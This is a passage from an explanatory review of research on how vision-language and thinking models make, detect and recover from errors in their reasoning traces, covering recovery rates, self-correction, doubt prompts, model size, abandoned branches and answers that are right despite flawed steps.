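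TRACE also identifies a "first failure step", the earliest sub-question on which an attempt departs from the majority, but only for attempts with wrong final answers. An evaluator interested in recovery would want the same information for right answers. The method would be especially useful for this because the model no longer has the picture when it reaches the main question and must rely on its answers to the sub-questions. A right answer after a misread value therefore has to come from another sub-answer, the wording of the question, or luck, rather than from a second look at the picture.

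Taking the picture away can lower accuracy. Before the researchers filtered out poor sets of sub-questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 48.2% with the method and 54.3% without it. They attribute the drop to sub-questions that did not capture everything in the picture.

### Finding planted visual errors

A model has to notice a misreading before it can correct it. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can recognize flawed reasoning about images. GPT-5 inserted a single error into otherwise plausible solutions to questions from MMMU, MathVista and three other benchmarks. Experts discarded all but 1,997 of the 10,000 candidates. Of these, 636 contain a misreading of the image. The rest contain a misuse of outside knowledge, a misunderstanding of the question or faulty reasoning.

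In the first task, a model is told there is an error and has to identify which of the four types it is. In the second, it can also answer that there is no error.

| | Names the type, told there is an error | Names the type, not told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 59.3% | 50.4% |

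Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on the first task. Every model did worse when it had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong, which is closer to checking its own trace. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B did much better on the first task than the instruct version, which scored 43.0%.

Random choice, which Shi and colleagues put at 23.5%, is too weak a baseline for these scores. Because 44% of the planted errors involve misused knowledge, a model that always gave that answer would score 44%. The Qwen instruct model and both Llama 4 models scored below 44%.

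These figures are weak evidence of how often the models would miss a visual error altogether. A model gets no credit if it finds the faulty sentence but labels a misreading as a reasoning error. But every solution in the benchmark is flawed, so a model that objects to everything is not penalized. Earlier multimodal benchmarks such as PRISM-Bench focus on which step is wrong, which is closer to the information a model needs to fix the error. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

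The benchmark also tests only recognition, and no model goes on to answer the question. To test recovery, an experimenter could plant a misreading, as in the text experiments, and let the model continue both with and without the picture. The results below are invented and show how the bakery question might continue after "Friday's dark bar reaches 50".

| Saturday in 20 continuations, with the picture | Without the picture | Likely explanation |
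|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | The model looked at the chart again |
| 17 | 16 | The model relied on its knowledge of bakeries or on something else in the text |
| 2 | 2 | The model accepted the planted value |

The experiment works best on questions whose wording favours a wrong option. If the bakery had sold the most rolls on a Thursday and the model returned to the right answer, it would be hard to explain the recovery by anything except the chart.

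### Looking again

Uppaal and colleagues tested the effect of using a second model to flag where the first went wrong. Their procedure stops the first model at its first unfaithful perception step and gives it feedback that the step doesn't match the image. The model then rewrites the step and continues from the corrected text. They tested this with ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter thinking model, on MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception.

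| Who looks for unfaithful steps | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |

When a strong model pointed out the errors, most corrections succeeded on the first attempt. ThinkLite-VL could evidently describe the pictures better than it had, and its main difficulty was identifying which statements were wrong. In a separate comparison on another benchmark, ThinkLite-VL was prompted to find unfaithful steps and scored 31 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98, but that score is probably inflated because the reference labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, a closely related model. The same relationship may also make the 1.7% in the table look better than it should, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged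 the final traces.

Reducing visual errors did not consistently improve accuracy. With Qwen as the detector, the unfaithful perception rate fell by three-quarters, but accuracy also fell by 3 points. With Claude, the rate was slightly lower than with Qwen, and accuracy rose by almost 5 points. Many of the removed errors may therefore have had no effect on the answer, like the imaginary label on Saturday's bar. Claude's feedback may also have helped in ways the rate doesn't measure.

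The procedure would lower a model's failure rate more than it would raise its Recovery Rate, because it deletes the false statement before the model can build on it. Traces that would have recovered without help would drop out of the Recovery Rate calculation, along with those that would not have recovered.

Without a second model, a thinking model has to re-examine the image on its own, and phrases such as "let me check the image" don't prove that it has. According to *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), thinking models become more detached from the image as their traces grow, and rely on the text they have already written. The paper attributes this to how the models use the image rather than to an inability to see it, because they can attend to it when forced to.

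This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking models neglect less of the picture than instruct models. Both could be true if thinking models examine the picture more thoroughly at the start and consult it less later. They would then overlook fewer details but have trouble noticing that an early description was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues did not record where in the trace visual failures occurred, so their data can't test this explanation.

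### When someone relies on the description

Misreading an image doesn't lower a model's benchmark score if the model still chooses the right option. But the error can matter a great deal when a person uses the reasoning as well as the answer, as a doctor might with a model's account of a medical image. Suppose a model correctly answers that a chest X-ray shows a tumour, but writes that the tumour is in the left lung when it is in the right. The answer would get full credit and the trace would count as a recovery, but a surgeon who relied on the description would look on the wrong side.

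For this kind of use, an evaluator should score the findings themselves, and even a low error rate per sentence may be too high. In ThinkLite-VL's unaided traces, 8.4% of perception steps were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 36% of descriptions with five such steps would contain at least one false statement. The 8.4% rate comes from a small general-purpose model on a difficult perception test, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for medical systems.

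Having a second model review the description would help only if that model could recognize the mistakes. In the biology and healthcare part of MMErroR, which includes questions on human anatomy and disease, the best model correctly named the type of error in 66.4% of cases, compared with 77% to 90% for human experts. Most of these questions come from general science benchmarks and are probably easier to check than real scans.

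How a model recovers also matters more here than on a benchmark. If it writes "left lung" and then "correction, the right lung", a careful reader gets the right location, but if it recovers silently, the false finding stays in the text and someone may copy it into the patient's record.

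## What recovery rates show about longer reasoning

Thinking models write much longer traces than instruct models and often score higher. One explanation is that the extra text gives them room to notice and fix their mistakes. If so, they should also recover more often than instruct models. Nyandwi and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, testing both kinds of model on six benchmarks.

### Recovery on six benchmarks

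| | Recovery Rate, thinking | Recovery Rate, instruct | Adjusted rate, thinking | Adjusted rate, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% | 4–5% | 2% |
| MathVista | 45.9% | 47.5% | 14–17% | 3–5% |
| MMMU | 32.9% | 33.8% | 13–14% | 8% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1% | 24.5% | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% | 13–15% | 5–6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% | 5% | 1% |

The paper reports the Recovery Rates but not the adjusted rates, which are estimates calculated from its other tables. The adjusted rates leave out recoveries that GPT-4o marked as lucky guesses. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how often traces with no marked failure ended in a correct answer.

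Nyandwi and colleagues report that thinking models recovered more than twice as often as instruct models on VisualPuzzles, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, which they describe as rewarding step-by-step computation. Recovery rates were about level on MathVista and MMMU, where thinking models did better because they failed less often. Instruct models recovered more often on LogiQA2, where quickly recognizing an argument's structure can help. They conclude that long reasoning helps when a task rewards computation and can hurt when quick recognition is enough.

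This grouping differs from the one in the study's design, which labeled VisualPuzzles and LogiQA2 "structure-focused" and MMMU and MMLU-Pro "knowledge-heavy". The recovery results put the two benchmarks in each pair into different groups. With only six benchmarks, it's easy to find a description of the tasks that fits the results, so the explanation needs testing on benchmarks classified in advance.

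After adjusting recovery rates to exclude correct answers that GPT-4o attributed to luck, thinking models lead on five benchmarks and tie on the sixth. Instruct models lose their lead on LogiQA2 and fall far behind on MathVista, because lucky guesses made up about nine-tenths of their recoveries on both. The thinking models' lead is modest in absolute terms, at roughly two to four more recoveries not attributed to luck per 100 traces on each of the five benchmarks.

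Part of the original interpretation still holds. Thinking models recover more often on VisualPuzzles, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro by either measure, and instruct models still have higher accuracy on LogiQA2. Quick recognition may well explain the LogiQA2 result, since a model that immediately recognizes the right option but argues for it poorly would get the lucky-guess label without having repaired anything. If answers labeled as lucky guesses earned no credit, thinking models would lead on LogiQA2 by 49.7% to 46.6%.

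### When more recovery brings no gain

Higher recovery does not always mean higher accuracy. The accuracy identity splits each accuracy gap between the two groups into one part due to recovery and another due to the number of flawed traces. These estimates assume that 98% of traces with no marked failure had correct answers, and positive values indicate an advantage for thinking models.

| | Accuracy gap, in points | From recovery | From the number of flawed traces |
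|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | +6.8 | +11.6 | −4.8 |
| MathVista | +10.9 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| MMMU | +6.8 | −0.6 | +7.4 |
| LogiQA2 | −4.3 | −7.0 | +2.7 |
| MATH-500 | +7.1 | +6.7 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.1 | +5.7 | −5.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, thinking models recovered 2.7 times as often as instruct models but were no more accurate. About 57% of their traces were flawed, compared with 51% for instruct models, and the extra failures offset the extra recoveries. The thinking models may have made more errors and repaired more, or GPT-4o may have marked more harmless slips as flaws in their longer traces. The same could be true of part of the VisualPuzzles result.

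Recovery therefore explains the thinking models' lead on VisualPuzzles and MATH-500, while the number of flawed traces explains it on MathVista and MMMU. Reporting only the Recovery Rate would give the wrong impression of MMLU-Pro, where thinking models would appear to have a large advantage, and of MathVista, where they would appear to have none.

### Self-correction in flawed traces

If thinking models recover by catching their own errors, traces that contain a self-correction should end correctly more often. Overall, the association is fairly weak. Text traces with a self-correction were right 71.3% of the time, while those without one were right 58.9% of the time. For image traces, the figures were 66.8% and 46.7%. The gap was much smaller in instruct models (5.5 points in text and 3.2 in images) than in thinking models (16.5 and 24.5).

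Among traces with a marked failure, however, Nyandwi and colleagues found that recovery was 39 points higher when the model corrected itself. Their explanation is that some behaviours matter mainly after a trace has gone wrong. That makes sense, because a model that has made no mistake gains nothing by correcting itself.

The size of the effect is doubtful because the 39 points come from the unexplained subset mentioned earlier, and the published tables suggest that the figure for all flawed traces is lower. An estimated 900 or so of the lucky guesses contained no self-correction, so they count as recoveries without one. Even if all the other recoveries contained a self-correction, the difference would be only about 30 to 35 points.

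Thinking models also produce most of the self-corrections, so a comparison that pools all models partly measures the difference between thinking and instruct models. The earlier comparison between traces of the same question avoids this problem and still shows a clear advantage for self-correction, mainly in the thinking model.

*AbductionBench* (2026) found a different pattern when it tested whether models can infer the best explanation for a set of observations. Across eight models, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty around the middle of a trace were more common when the final answer was wrong. The comparison was within datasets, not within questions, so hard questions may have caused both the backtracking and the wrong answers. The earliest sign of a wrong answer was an unresolved contradiction, which was more common in failing traces from the first steps. Models can evidently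 backtrack many times without resolving the contradiction.

### Prompting a model to doubt itself

Nyandwi and colleagues also tried to change the behaviours directly. They ran the thinking version of Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks with no added prompt, with a calibration prompt and with a doubt prompt. The calibration prompt, described earlier, asked the model, among other things, to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning. The doubt prompt asked it to express doubt at every step, note any confusion before continuing and add caveats even when fairly confident.

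| | | Calibration prompt | No added prompt | Doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Recovery | 68.9% | 57.1% | 46.2% |
| | Accuracy | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Recovery | 20.2% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| | Accuracy | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | Recovery | 34.8% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| | Accuracy | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The doubt prompt lowered recovery and accuracy on all three benchmarks. Recovery on MATH-500 fell by 11 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 22 points if the flawed traces are treated as independent samples. The calibration prompt raised recovery on the two mathematics sets but not on GPQA.

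It's hard to tell which instruction made the difference, because each prompt changed several behaviours. On MATH-500, the calibration prompt raised the share of traces marked as well calibrated only from 58.6% to 62.0%. Its largest effect was to cut the share expressing uncertainty from 55.0% to 33.8%. Marks for noticing missing information fell slightly under the calibration prompt, even though it asked for more of this behaviour, and rose under the doubt prompt. There was also no neutral prompt of similar length to check whether any extra instruction might have had some effect.

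The doubt prompt probably also made the model write more. In the main runs, Qwen3 models had a limit of 16,384 tokens. If the same limit applied here, some traces may have reached it before giving an answer and so counted as failures to recover. Both prompts may also have changed which errors the model made, as well as how often it repaired them.

Still, the result is evidence against doubt being the cause of recovery. Under the doubt prompt, 97.6% of the MATH-500 traces expressed uncertainty, yet the model recovered less. Doubt may help when something in the trace prompts it and hurt when the model has to express it at every step.

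### Why recovery can fall as models grow

Nyandwi and colleagues also measured recovery on MATH-500 in Qwen3 thinking models of six sizes. The last two columns are estimates from the accuracy identity.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Recovery Rate | Flawed traces per 100 | Flawed traces with wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 52.6% | 28.4% | 65 | 47 |
| 1.7 billion | 71.4% | 47.0% | 52 | 28 |
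| 4 billion | 90.6% | 71.8% | 28 | 8 |
| 8 billion | 85.1% | 59.1% | 33 | 14 |
| 14 billion | 92.3% | 60.9% | 15 | 6 |
| 32 billion | 89.4% | 48.6% | 17 | 9 |

Recovery rises steeply up to 4 billion parameters and then falls by 23 points. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 8 to 39 points. But the largest model isn't clearly worse at mathematics than the 4-billion-parameter model, and it wrote fewer flawed traces.

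The last two columns show how this can happen. Between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the number of flawed traces falls from 28 to 17 per 100, but the number that end in a wrong answer barely changes, so nearly all of the drop is in flawed traces with right answers. Suppose the larger model differs only in avoiding the 11 errors that are easiest to fix, which the smaller one makes and then repairs. Its recovery rate would be about 53% (9 of 17) instead of 71% (20 of 28), even though its accuracy and its ability to repair any particular error would be the same. Finding out whether the larger model is also worse at repairing the remaining errors would require planted errors.

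Other features of the series make it a poor guide to the effect of size. The 4-billion-parameter model beats the 8-billion one by more than 5 points. In the main study, the 4-billion thinking model was a later release, labelled 2507, and if the size series used it too, its peak may reflect newer training. The 8-billion result is also surprisingly low. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B, 12 points above the result in the size series. A different token limit, prompt or method of extracting answers could explain the gap. If so, some of the "unrecovered" failures in the size series came from the test setup rather than the model's reasoning.

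The instruct models in the series recovered far less often, with recovery rates ranging from 1.8% at the smallest size to 15.7% at 14 billion parameters. But they belong to the older Qwen2.5 family, so this comparison can't separate the effect of long reasoning from the effects of other improvements in the newer models.

On MathVista, where the thinking and instruct models both come from the Qwen3-VL family, size had no consistent effect on recovery rates. Thinking models recovered at rates of 48.1%, 48.5%, 38.2% and 43.7% as size increased from 2 to 32 billion parameters. At the largest size, the thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of traces, compared with 11.3% for the instruct model, but the thinking models' lead in accuracy had shrunk from 18.3 percentage points to 1.7.

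### Does the extra text change the answer?

These comparisons all involve models that differ in more than trace length. A better test keeps the model and question fixed and measures the effect of the additional text.

Kang and colleagues measured how often the text a model writes after first reaching an answer changes whether its answer is correct. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight thinking models on five sets of competition mathematics. A language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. They call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change whether the answer was correct, usually because they confirmed the previous answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

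Most reflections follow an answer that is already right and can't be corrected, so the 2% understates how well the model corrects its mistakes. A measure closer to a recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model had corrected by the end. The table estimates this share from the published accuracies, after subtracting right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

| | MATH-500: first and final accuracy | Wrong first answers repaired | AIME 2024: first and final accuracy | Wrong first answers repaired |
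|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2%, 97.4% | 67% | 81.7%, 82.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2%, 98.4% | 67% | 89.6%, 90.0% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9%, 93.9% | 33% | 76.4%, 78.5% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2%, 90.8% | 38% | 53.3%, 52.1% | None |

By this measure, models correct a good share of their wrong first answers on easier problems and almost none on harder ones. They also reflect more on the easier problems, where fewer first answers are wrong. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024.

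Some of the MATH-500 repairs may not be real. Answers there can be fractions or expressions, which a checking program may reject for their form even when they are correct, whereas AIME answers are whole numbers. One hint of this comes from a further experiment, in which Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a first answer. The model scored 94.4% on MATH-500, although the earlier analysis had found only 92.2% of its first answers correct.

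The early-stopping experiment gives the most direct evidence about cause because it changes only the length of the model's reasoning. On average across the five sets, stopping early shortened the traces by 30% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell by 3.0 to 5.8 points on each set, although on AIME the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. So the text after a first answer does improve accuracy, but not by much for its length. Boppana and colleagues report a similar trade-off. They stopped the reasoning when a probe of the model's internal state indicated that it had settled on its answer, which used up to 68% fewer tokens with minimal loss of accuracy.

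Neither experiment tests repairs that come before the first answer. In the baker's problem, "6 × 12 = 74. Wait, it's 72. So 52 are left" contains only one candidate answer, and it is right, so Kang and colleagues would count no reflection and no correction. These early repairs may be more common than later ones. In the traces where Nyandwi and colleagues located self-corrections, the first one came about a third of the way through on average, and 99% came before the model committed to its answer. Recovery could therefore account for much of a thinking model's accuracy even though the model seldom changes a stated answer.

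### The cost of abandoned attempts

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 traces per question from each of ten thinking models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. In most of the models, shorter traces on the same question were right more often, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning generally helped a model recover. Traces that spent less of their length reviewing earlier work were also right more often in most of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy.

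The best predictor of a correct answer was the share of a trace's steps that were in abandoned branches. Traces with a smaller share were more often correct in all ten models and on both sets of questions. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each problem in AIME 2025 and kept the one with the smallest share, accuracy was about 5 to 13 points higher than with a random choice. A selection rule only has to predict which traces are right, so this gain does not establish that abandoned branches cause errors, although Feng and colleagues present it as causal evidence. A model that has trouble with a problem will abandon more attempts and fail more often, even if the abandoned attempts do no harm.

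Their other experiment does give evidence about cause. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them just after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then deleted the branch, or replaced it with a short summary, and ran eight continuations again. The percentages are the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
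|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points, so failed attempts left in the text made the model less likely to succeed even after it had given up on them. Abandoning a bad approach is therefore a weaker form of recovery than it looks, because the discarded text can still cause later errors.

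The effect is probably smaller for traces in general. Feng and colleagues edited only traces that ended in wrong answers, where an abandoned branch is most likely to have done damage. In a trace that reached the right answer, a failed attempt may have ruled out a bad route or suggested a better one, so deleting it could lower the success rate. Repeating the experiment on traces with right answers would show how often that happens.

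Zhu and colleagues concluded that extra computation offers limited benefit in wrong traces, because these traces continue at length after their first error. But they labelled a step invalid only if it introduced an error that prevented a right answer. This definition excludes errors that the model later repaired, so the finding can't show how often longer reasoning leads to a repair.

### When models check their own steps

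Extra reasoning can repair an error only if the model recognizes it. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of a solution through long traces, measured how often models approved impossible steps when they went back to check them. The rate was 49% on PlanBench (planning problems), 57% on the 24 Game (making 24 from four numbers), and 89% on ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles).

When a repeated check reversed the earlier verdict, the model often acted on it. On ZebraLogic, it dropped the branch within ten steps in 71% of such cases, compared with 4% when the verdict stayed the same. Models very rarely rejected a correct solution once they had one. The main obstacle to recovery on these puzzles was therefore detecting errors, and a model that approves nine in ten of its impossible steps will gain little from checking them again in the same way.

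*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar weakness on an open-ended task, where models had to supply test questions that obeyed certain rules, such as not copying existing ones. After a failed attempt, each model reflected on what had gone wrong and tried again. Pass rates improved, but in 85% of 567 attempts the model repeated the same category of failure. Thinking models improved by 4 percentage points on average and other models by 11. This difference could be due to chance, since there were just 40 and 24 sessions respectively, but the results give no sign that thinking models reflect better. In one example, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying and then chose a prohibited question.

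### More text or different training

A thinking model differs from an instruct model in its training as well as in how much it can write, and the training could improve its answers without making it better at correcting its mistakes. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on long traces with correct answers. They made several versions of the training data by cutting each trace after its first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth, and kept the total number of tokens the same in every version.

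Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. The models had learned to write thousands of additional tokens of reflection, but most of the gain came from better first answers. When the training traces came from Qwen3-8B, first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for only 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, reflections accounted for 1.15 points out of 3.8.

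Training specifically on corrections didn't raise the recovery rate either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that corrected a wrong candidate answer from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the chance that a trained model would follow a wrong candidate with a right one was about 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but it increased the contribution of reflections by at most 0.3 points.

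These results suggest that much of the advantage of thinking models comes from reasoning better before they first state an answer. They may make fewer intermediate errors, recover from them better, or both, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

Nyandwi and colleagues have some evidence on when in training the longer, more hesitant style appears. They compared thinking and instruct versions of OLMo-3-7B that share a base model and had been fine-tuned on examples but had not yet gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning. The thinking version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces and the instruct version in 1.0%, so fine-tuning on example traces is enough to produce self-correction. Self-correction also remained more common in thinking models when they compared text traces of similar length, except among the shortest. They did not compare Recovery Rates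 at equal length, which would help most here.

An experimenter could separate the two causes by starting from the same flawed partial trace and varying the model and the token budget independently:

1. Cut a trace just after an error that would lead to a wrong answer.
2. Let a thinking model continue, and require an answer after 200, 1,000 or 5,000 tokens.
3. Do the same with an instruct model from the same family.
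4. Compare the share of right answers at each budget, with continuations from an unaltered trace as a control.

If both models recover more often as the budget grows, extra computation is helping, and if the thinking model recovers more often at every budget, training has made a difference that length can't explain. The planted-error experiment in which QwQ-32B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model continued each other's traces suggests that recovery depends on the model, but it did not control how much each could write. An instruct model forced to continue for 5,000 tokens may repeat itself instead of reasoning, so the experimenter should check that the extra text contains new work.

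### Small models and hidden traces

The models in the main comparison are small, and even the largest in the size series has only 32 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable, and their recovery rates on these benchmarks would be hard to measure. A model that gets 98% of 350 MATH-500 problems right gets only seven wrong, so its recovery rate would depend mostly on how many harmless slips the judge found in its correct solutions.

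Evaluators outside the companies also often can't see the full traces of proprietary models. Feng and colleagues could include only two such models with readable traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Nyandwi and colleagues checked their findings on seven frontier models with the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, but had to use the visible responses. Responses with a self-correction were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for responses without one, which is similar to the pattern in small models. They used this check to compare behaviours, and it provides little evidence about recovery in hidden reasoning.

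A recovery rate calculated from visible responses could be badly wrong. Suppose a model makes an error in 30 of 100 traces and repairs it in 20 of those 30, for a true recovery rate of 67%. If the responses shown to the user leave out the mistakes the model fixed, a judge will find errors only in the 10 responses with wrong answers, and the measured recovery rate will be zero.

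## What flawed but correct answers do to scores and training

To judge how far to trust a benchmark score, readers need to know the fraction of right answers that came with flawed reasoning, not the recovery rate. That fraction also matters to developers because they train models on attempts that reach the right answer.

### How many right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Uesato and colleagues had people check 200 correct answers on GSM8K from each of ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The share of these answers with a wrong step ranged from 3.4% to 19.8%, depending on how the researchers had trained the version and chosen among its solutions. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues found that this share rises steeply as problems get harder. This held for every model whose solutions they studied, and no model was much worse than the rest.

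More recent figures mostly come from automatic judges. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to evaluate three models' correct-answer solutions to problems from DAPO-Math, a mathematics training set. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to evaluate 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row of the table is an estimate from the accuracy equation.

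| Source | Problems | Models that wrote the solutions | Judge | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | Ten versions of one 70B model | People | 3.4% to 19.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K | Open Qwen and Llama models | Experts | 3.5% |
| | MATH | | | 18.8% |
| | OlympiadBench | | | 32.2% |
| | Omni-MATH | | | 51.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | DAPO-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 20% to 40% |
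| | AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B after training on answers | Qwen3-32B | 15.5% |
| | AIME 2025 | | | 10.9% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | | | 45.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26.3% |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | MATH-500 | Small thinking and instruct models | GPT-4o | About 15% and 7% |

The problems, models and judges all change between rows, so the rows don't form a trend over time. The four expert-labelled figures are the best evidence that problem difficulty matters. However, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts couldn't agree, and agreement was lowest on the hardest problems.

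The answer format also seems to affect how often right answers follow flawed reasoning. For the same model, the share of right answers with flaws was about three to four times as large on GPQA, which provides answer options, as on AIME. When Ding and colleagues checked 20 right answers from each set by hand, they found flaws in 10 from GPQA, 4 from AIME 2024 and 1 from AIME 2025. The samples are small, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the order matches the judge's results.

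### Scores and rankings when the steps count

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far accuracy can fall when graders also check the steps. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new Olympiad-level test problems, in which the model must either name the relation between two expressions or find the best constant for an inequality. One judge checks the answer, and four others check the steps for reasoning from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution counts only if it passes all five judges.

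The answer is much easier to get than the proof. For example, a model might be asked to compare *a* + *b* with 2√(*ab*) for positive numbers *a* and *b*. If both are 1, the expressions are equal. If they are 1 and 4, the first is 5 and the second is 4. A model that tries these two cases and answers "≥" is right, but the cases don't prove that this holds for other numbers.

Among the 29 models that Sheng and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 points when steps were graded. Under step grading, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% with a limit of either 5,000 or 40,000 tokens, and o3 levelled off at about 31%. Thinking models beat chat models on final answers, but that lead often collapsed under step grading. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The judge for calculation errors also matched human labels on only 71% of the solutions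 used to validate it, so some of the drop may be due to judge error.

Step grading can even reverse a ranking. The next table lists the approximate accuracy of each model that Nyandwi and colleagues tested, along with an estimate of how often the model answered correctly without a marked failure.

| | Right, thinking | Right, instruct | Right with no marked failure, thinking | Right with no marked failure, instruct |
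|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 36% | 30% | 17% | 23% |
| LogiQA2 | 54% | 58% | 48% | 45% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 52% | 42% | 48% |

Thinking models lose their lead on VisualPuzzles and gain one on LogiQA2, and instruct models go from a tie to a lead on MMLU-Pro. The VisualPuzzles reversal is the least certain, since GPT-4o marked some failure in about 82% of the thinking models' traces there, and nearly all of them could count as flawed because of post-hoc rationalization, a label that the text alone can't confirm.

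### When only the answer matters

When a model factors a large number, multiplying the factors quickly shows whether the answer is correct, even if the trace contains mistakes. A completed Sudoku can also be checked without the trace. In these cases the check is enough, and grading the trace spends effort on text that nobody will read. Uesato and colleagues mention chip design, where engineers can measure a layout's power consumption and area directly, while judging each design choice would take detailed expert knowledge.

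Errors are also part of searching for a solution. A mathematician's scratch paper is full of failed substitutions and false guesses, which don't count against the finished proof. A model that wrote only high-confidence steps would never try a doubtful approach that happens to work. Some errors are also trivial. Uesato and colleagues present as flawed a trace for a GSM8K problem about face masks, in which one of their models wrote "there are 2 days in a day" but then correctly multiplied 6 by 2.

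Checking answers also takes little labeling. In their study, an answer label took one to four tokens per question, while a full worked solution took hundreds. The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer error rates.

All of this holds as long as someone can check each answer and nobody uses anything else the model wrote. But people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on problems without an answer key. Trying a few values works for many inequality questions and fails for others. To compare *x*² with *x* for positive *x*, a model might try 2 and 3, conclude that the square is always larger, and miss that the square is smaller when *x* is ½.

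Ye and colleagues found some evidence that correct answers can differ in reliability. They took problems that two trained models had both solved, one trained on answers alone and the other with their method for filtering out flawed solutions. They restarted each solution eight times from every step. Restarts from the second model's solutions reached the right answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the benchmark. These gaps were much larger than the difference in accuracy between the models. Since the models had different training, the gaps may reflect more than the soundness of the steps.

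Sound steps may also help a system decide which answers to trust. Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to score answers and withheld the 30% rated least likely to be correct. This cut the error rate on the remaining questions to about a fifth of its original level for models trained on worked solutions, but only to about a third for a model trained on final answers. They suggest that the reward model's scores may have been more reliable for sounder traces, though they did not test that explanation separately.

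A flawed trace does more direct harm when someone relies on the explanation, as a student does with a worked solution or a surgeon with the description of a scan. Ling and colleagues point out that developers also fine-tune models on traces from other models and use traces to annotate datasets, so a wrong step can spread to other models even if the answer was right.

The trace matters most when nobody can check the answer. For an open research question, the written argument may be the only evidence a reader has, and an argument with a flawed step gives no good reason to believe its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. The inequalities were originally a case like this, because mathematicians want the proof. The symbol "≥" is a substitute that a program can grade.

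### How a reward for the answer reaches the steps

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a question, and a program compares each answer with the key. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

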